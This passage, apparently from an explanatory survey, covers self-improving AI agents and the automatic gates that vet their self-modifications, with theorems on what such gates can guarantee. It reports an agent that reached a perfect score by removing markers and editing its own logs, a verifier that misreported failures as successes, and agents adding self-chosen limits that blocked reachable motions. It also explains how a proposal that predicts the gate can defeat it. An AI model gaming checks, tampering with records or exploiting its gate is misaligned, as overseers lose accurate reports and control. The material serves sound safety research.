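- successors or other systems pick up an unsafe tendency

The categories overlap, and the survey warns against assuming too quickly that a fault was inherited. Two descendants may share a fault because both were exposed to the same bad data, not because they got it from a common ancestor. The survey also warns that better performance alone doesn't show that a descendant is still safe.

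The October survey by Pu and colleagues found that studies of reused improvement mechanisms mostly measure gains in capability and focus less on whether constraints held and people could still intervene. Measurements like those of Shao and colleagues are therefore scarce for agents that also rewrite the way they improve.

### A verifier that was wrong from the start

An agent that practises without supervision also has to judge its own attempts. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to control simulated robots. In one part of the study, the agents received no instructions and no outside judgment of whether they had succeeded, so each had to invent its own practice tasks and its own test of success.

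In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 built a verifier to decide whether the robot had put an object in the right place. The agent calibrated it on 16 attempts, including three failures in which the object happened not to move. A rule that checked only whether the object had moved would therefore have classified all 16 attempts correctly.

The verifier declared success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Its verdict also determined when the robot stopped, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and it carried over to every later session. The run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without this verifier reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The verifier may not explain the whole gap, because runs with identical setups often had very different success rates in this study.

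Luo and colleagues cite the case in their October review as a reason to keep a test of success that the system cannot rewrite. They also discuss verifiers that become outdated as a robot improves and starts to fail in subtler ways. The original study describes a simpler problem, in which the verifier was badly calibrated from the start and nothing in the process required anyone to recheck it.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains why such errors spread. The same verifier may be used to choose training data, rank candidate programs, supply rewards and approve or block actions. A wrong verdict affects all four uses and looks like a correct result in each.

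Saved lessons can also be too cautious. Wang and colleagues examined 116 failed or partly failed attempts by programs that controlled real robot arms. In 87, the program stopped at a limit, rule or motion that the agent had chosen itself, typically after a single incident during practice. One agent had set the arm's maximum reach at 0.49 metres with the gripper held vertically. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres.

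### What anyone could have predicted

Before the 2025 runs, a sensible forecaster would have expected the best score to rise, because the archive prevented it from falling and the first agent was deliberately simple. Some of the changes were also predictable. The first agent could edit a file only by replacing the whole file, so a more precise editing tool was an obvious improvement to try, and the machine added one.

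It was much harder to predict which version of such a tool would work. Different attempts at the same feature performed very differently, and about half of all changes left an agent unable to edit code. Two ancestors of the winning SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A forecaster who judged each change by its immediate result would have abandoned that line at round 4.

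According to Luo and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers found that an agent's own score correlated only weakly with the quality of its descendants, at 0.27 to 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match. A score pooled over the agent's existing descendants correlated more strongly, at 0.63 to 0.78, but it is available only after the machine has made and tested some of them.

*Predict Before You Modify* describes another system, which gives the agent a model that predicts the result of each change before the agent makes it, and revises that model as results come in. The researchers compared this system with a version whose predictive model stayed fixed, but the difference was too uncertain to show that revising the model had helped.

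Without an archive or some other way to discard bad changes, it is uncertain even whether an agent's score will rise or fall. In the robot study by Wang and colleagues, agents saved skills and notes from one task to the next. On the hardest simulated tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no saved material and 42.4% with material it had saved itself. With material that Claude Opus 5 had saved, it succeeded 60.6% of the time. Luo and colleagues also describe a simulated study in which an agent adopted new skills over 123 rounds. The changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were meant for.

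### What the records let people reconstruct

People could explain much of this afterwards because the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive links each agent to its parent, its code changes and its test results. Zhang and colleagues used it to trace many later agents back to one ancestor, number 24, which had gained a tool for replacing an exact piece of text. The same records let them discover that the perfect score came from removing the markers, and would let an operator return to any earlier version.

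Luo and colleagues recommend keeping more than the code change itself, because the code doesn't show everything about the change's origin. They would also record which model proposed it, the prompt or memory that model used, the versions of the data and the evaluator, the test results and the decision to accept the change. With these records for the agent with the bad verifier, an operator could find every session that relied on that verifier. But the agent's own verdicts would still list 699 successes, and a separate judgement of what the robot had done was needed to find that most of them were failures.

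Restoring an agent's earlier version also can't undo what the agent did in the meantime. If a new version of the file-tidying assistant deletes the only backup, going back to the previous version won't recover the backup.

The agent must also be unable to edit the records. The agent with the perfect score had altered its own logs, which were part of the code it was allowed to edit. The evidence survived because the archive was part of the outer loop, which the agent could not edit.

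## What an automatic check on self-made changes can guarantee

A gate is a procedure that automatically accepts or rejects proposed self-modifications. It might be a set of tests, an automated reviewer or a reward model (a neural network that rates outputs). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the gate was a fixed outer loop that selected which new agents joined the archive. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) worked out what a gate can guarantee.

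In their model, a change replaces the current program p with a new program q. The gate V is a program that reads both, always finishes, and outputs "accept" or "reject". The true score J(p) measures how good p is, and there may be no program that computes it. The change is an improvement if J(q) is greater than J(p). A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts every improvement.

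### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

No gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple true score. Let J be 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when started on the input 0, and let J be 0 otherwise. Suppose the present program p just outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Someone proposes this replacement:

```
q:   run V on the pair (p, q)
     if V accepts, output 0
     if V rejects, output 1
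```

As in the halting proof, q can obtain its own text, and q always finishes because V does. If V accepts the change, q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects it, q outputs 1 and would have been an improvement, so V is not complete.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and is higher for some programs than for others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, since "better than p" is a semantic property of q. Their second theorem goes further by addressing an easier task, in which a searcher reads the code of whatever generates the proposals and has to return just one improvement if any exists.

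The searcher fails on a list that starts with a program q and continues with endless copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks q and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks q, then q is no better than p. If it picks p or returns nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

Like Rice's theorem, these results concern worst cases. They matter most when the proposing system can predict the gate's verdicts, for example because it has seen many past ones.

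### Coins, secrecy and human reviewers

A gate that always finishes cannot avoid the impossibility result by flipping coins, even though no proposal could then compute the verdict in advance. This holds even if the gate only has to give the right verdict at least two thirds of the time for every pair of programs. Because the gate finishes on every sequence of flips, it can use only finitely many sequences for a given pair, so another program can try them all and return the more common verdict. For example, if the gate flips three coins and accepts on six of the eight possible sequences, it accepts 75% of the time. It would accept a change that isn't an improvement at most a third of the time, so this change must be an improvement. The second program would therefore be a sound and complete gate without any randomness, which is impossible.

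In other words, q can't foresee the coins, but it can calculate the odds and do the opposite of the likelier verdict.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, so the guarantee is still false. Secrecy also weakens over time, because each verdict gives the proposer some information about the gate.

The theorem covers only gates that a computer program can carry out, so it doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person. In the proof, q must run the gate as a subroutine, and nobody has the code for a human reviewer's judgement. Reviewers still make ordinary mistakes, and a system that could predict a reviewer well enough could exploit that person as it would exploit a program.

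### A gate that demands proofs

A gate is sound if it accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine requires, and if its proof system proves only true statements. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements.

The gate must miss infinitely many true improvements. A program could list every change the gate would ever accept by going through all possible proofs in order. But no program can list exactly the true improvements, because to confirm that q is better than p, it would have to confirm that p scores 0, and p may score 0 because it runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, we could add them to the list of accepted changes and get a complete list of improvements, which no program can produce.

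For instance, suppose p simulates Antihydra and outputs 1 if Antihydra halts, while q simply outputs 1. Replacing p with q is an improvement if and only if Antihydra runs forever, and nobody has proved that it does.

With this score, when an improvement has no proof, the unproved claim is always about the old program, p, because a record of the new program q's run already proves that q outputs 1. If p outputs 0, every improvement on it has a proof. If the score instead depends on a rule such as "never delete the backup", the claim about the new program becomes the difficult one to prove, because the proof must cover everything that program might ever do.

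### What a time limit restores

Real gates usually test programs under a time limit. Let the measured score be 1 if a program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can be reliable for this score if it also limits the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. The gate runs each proposal for up to T steps and returns the first that scores higher than the present program. It therefore returns only proposals that raise the measured score, and it always finds one if any of the proposals does.

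The self-referential trick no longer works, because q would have to run the gate, and the gate runs q for up to T steps. Running the gate takes q past its own time limit, so q scores 0 and the gate correctly rejects it.

The same approach works for an agent that interacts with its surroundings if further conditions hold, such as a fixed number of rounds and finitely many possible observations. It can be very slow, though. With 10 possible observations in each of 20 rounds, the gate may have to check 10²⁰ histories.

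The guarantee covers only the measured score, and the true score can fall while the measured one rises. Suppose there are ten tasks. The true score is the number that a program eventually gets right, and the measured score is the number that it gets right within the time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly for the test. Each update then makes one task fast and another task wrong:

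| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by its own measure. The test can't detect the loss because it scores both slow correct answers and wrong answers as 0. This example involves no tampering with the test, unlike the case of the agent that earned a perfect score by removing markers from its logs.

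Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit for each round and an occasional longer one. A test that waited for the slow answers would score version 0 at 10 and version 5 at 5. The owners could then go back to version 0 if they had kept it. With a long test after every second update, they would lose at most two tasks before noticing. But the longer test also has a time limit, and someone could build the same kind of example around it. It is still an open question how quickly the true score can fall if the system adapts to the schedule of long tests.

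### Total risk against total benefit

Even rare errors add up over many updates, though most owners would accept a gate that is occasionally wrong. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether a gate can keep its total risk limited while accepting good changes indefinitely.

In round n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts a change if it is harmful, and let gₙ be the probability that it accepts a change if it is safe. The sum of all the δₙ should be finite and the sum of all the gₙ infinite. The gate judges each change by certain measurable features, such as the average size of a network's weights. Scrivens assumes that these features overlap, so that any set of feature values that safe changes can produce may also come from harmful ones. Under a further condition on how much the two groups differ, this gives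 the bound

gₙ ≤ C × δₙᵝ

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. For example, if δₙ = 1/n² and β = 0.75, then gₙ is at most C/n¹·⁵. These limits add up to about 2.6C, however many rounds there are, so the gate eventually accepts almost nothing.

Scrivens proves this whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. The proof does not cover some slower schedules whose sum is still finite, such as 1/(n ln² n).

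A second theorem gives the exact limit for a finite number of rounds. Suppose each change gets a single score. The scores of harmful changes follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of safe changes follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, is the separation Δ. Over N rounds with a total risk of B, the sum of the gₙ is at most

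N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a million rounds, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, the gate may accept one harmful change in a million. It must therefore set its threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average harmful change. That is 3.75 above the average safe change, and only about 87 safe changes in a million score that high.

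Strictly, these figures describe a million harmful changes and a million safe ones. If a million proposals were half harmful and half safe, a limit of one expected error in total would allow the check to accept about 76 safe changes. The calculation also counts every safe change as a benefit, although some may do nothing useful.

Scrivens contrasts the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that verifies changes instead of classifying them. That figure is a million multiplied by one half, which assumes a verifier that makes no errors and passes half of all safe changes. Whether a real verifier would pass half depends on how large the proposed changes are.

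### What each gate can inspect

The verifier starts from a controller that has already been checked. Suppose the controller keeps a robot at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios, and that changing its weights by a total distance x shifts the robot's path by at most L times x. Any change smaller than r = m/L then keeps the robot clear of the obstacles in these scenarios, so the verifier accepts changes smaller than r and rejects all others. In one example, m is 0.326 and L is 44.57, so r is about 0.0073.

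This rule is also a classifier, because it sorts changes by one measurable feature, their distance from the checked weights. That feature violates the assumption about overlap, since every change closer than r is safe. A classifier given the distance and r can copy the verifier exactly. The contrast is therefore between a gate with a proven safe region and one with only ambiguous features. Scrivens lists perfectly separating features as an exception to the theorem, but still concludes that safety gates should use "verification, not classification". That is good advice when someone can calculate L, but it doesn't follow that classifiers with the same information would fail.

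The experiments also test the two kinds of gate on different changes. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a controller with 240 weights. The test changes altered each weight at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 19% of such changes were safe. None of the classifiers met both conditions.

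The verifier accepted all 500 changes it was tested on. All 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well. These changes had a standard deviation of 0.00033 per weight, about 30 times smaller than at the classifiers' scale, where the verifier accepted no changes.

A system can still cover a larger distance in small steps if someone checks it again at each new position. In one run, ten such stages raised the small controller's score while its margin m fell from 0.357 to 0.050. In a harder test with a simulated robot arm, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A verifier with correct values of m and L can't accept an unsafe change, so at least one of the estimates must have been wrong.

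Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The changes affected only 147,456 additional weights. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value, so the test did not measure harmful behaviour. All 50 random changes inside the safe region passed, which is encouraging but also consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%.

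The value of L was an estimate from 100 random trials, multiplied by five for caution. It implied a radius of about 97, but the test used 2.53, half the overall size of the trained weights. Scrivens reports that the gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes. The test sampled 50 changes inside the region, all safe and accepted, and 100 outside, of which 92 were safe but rejected, so the gate accepted 50 of 142 safe changes. With 500 samples inside the region instead of 50, the figure would have been about 84%, so it doesn't measure how many real updates would pass.

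In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7.6 billion weights, the results depended heavily on the definition of "safe". When safety meant passing ten adversarial prompts, Scrivens found no violations. In a second run with 50 prompts, the periodic check rejected 20 of the 49 versions it examined, and the final model didn't pass.

### Collecting more evidence

A gate can also increase the separation by testing each change more thoroughly. If it averages several independent measurements, the random errors partly cancel, and the separation grows with the square root of the number of measurements. With the same limit of one harmful change in a million, Scrivens's formula gives:

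| Measurements per change | Separation | Safe changes accepted per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 87 |
| 4 | 2 | about 2,950 |
| 9 | 3 | about 39,800 |
| 25 | 5 | about 597,000 |

With 25 measurements, the classifier does better than the verifier's 500,000. But the theorem still applies in the long run for any fixed number of measurements, so that number has to keep growing.

*Statistical Gödel Machines*, by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), describes an automatic check that replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test on new data. The check limits the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. If that limit is 5%, test number k can have an error rate of 5% divided by k(k + 1). The first test's rate is then 2.5%, the second's is 0.83%, and the rates never add up to more than 5%.

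Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. Suppose a change raises the average score by five percentage points, and the gate should have at least a 90% chance of accepting it. By their formula, about 9,500 comparisons are enough in the first test and about 20,100 in the hundredth. The gate can therefore keep total risk below 5% and still accept at least 90% of changes this size.

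The guarantee covers only the chosen score, so it would not prevent the loss in the ten-task example. It also doesn't ensure that the system will find any improvements.

Limiting the chance of even one mistake can make a gate reject many useful changes. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) propose TRUST, a gate that instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad. They tested it on agents that revise their own prompts, tools and other software, using three benchmarks and two language models. On average, 45.59% of accepted updates were inferior with a simple gate that accepted any update with a higher test score, compared with 2.78% with TRUST.

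The theorem behind TRUST allows small losses. If the owners tolerate a loss of up to one percentage point per update, an update that loses 0.9 points doesn't count as unacceptable. Twenty of these in a row would lose 18 points without violating the guarantee. The theorem also assumes a limit on how much reusing test questions inflates later candidates' scores.

### Improvements that outrun the data

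Reusing the same data is especially risky if the system can also widen the range of things it can learn. A change can raise the score the system uses to judge itself while destroying the conditions under which its results would carry over to new cases. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

One of their examples is a learner that labels points on a line as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points, so with 20 training examples, a learner that has reached degree 19 can get a perfect score even if the labels came from coin flips. That score is no evidence that the learner will label new points correctly, even if each increase in degree improved it.

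The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points for which a class of predictors can match every possible labelling. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Let G be the set of all predictors the system could ever reach by its own rule for changing itself. Wang and colleagues prove that G is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" here means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to find a predictor almost as good as the best one in G, whatever the source of the data. The examples must be independent and come from the same source as the future cases.

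Limiting each version of the system separately is not enough. For example, if each version uses a single fixed labelling rule, it has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can switch to any rule can still match any set of labels.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of data. Large neural networks often work well on new cases without such a guarantee, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. An infinite VC dimension is also impossible on a real computer, because a system that fits in n bits has at most 2ⁿ versions and therefore a VC dimension of at most n. For one gigabyte, that limit is about 8 billion, which is far too large to guarantee anything from a few thousand test results. In practice, a guarantee depends on how flexible the system can become relative to the amount of data it has.

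Their remedy is a gate that accepts a change only if it meets two conditions. The new version must belong to a family of predictors that has a capped VC dimension and was fixed before anyone looked at the test data. The measured error must also fall by more than chance could explain. Suppose the cap and the amount of test data ensure that every measured error is within two percentage points of the true error. If the owners want each change to reduce the true error by at least one point, the gate must require a measured fall of five points. If the measured error falls from 30% to 25%, for example, the true error was at least 28% before and is at most 27% now.

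This gate can also accept only a limited number of changes. If the true error starts at 30% and the best predictor in the family has an error of 10%, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. Further progress would require a smaller minimum gain, or a larger family and usually more data.

A system that judges itself by its score may improve that score by raising the cap, because a more flexible version can fit the same data better. The guarantee therefore holds only if the system can't change the gate, or if every permitted change to the gate preserves the cap. Wu and colleagues impose a similar condition on their own gate by forbidding the system to rewrite the evaluator, the rules for access to the test data or the record of how much of the error budget it has used.
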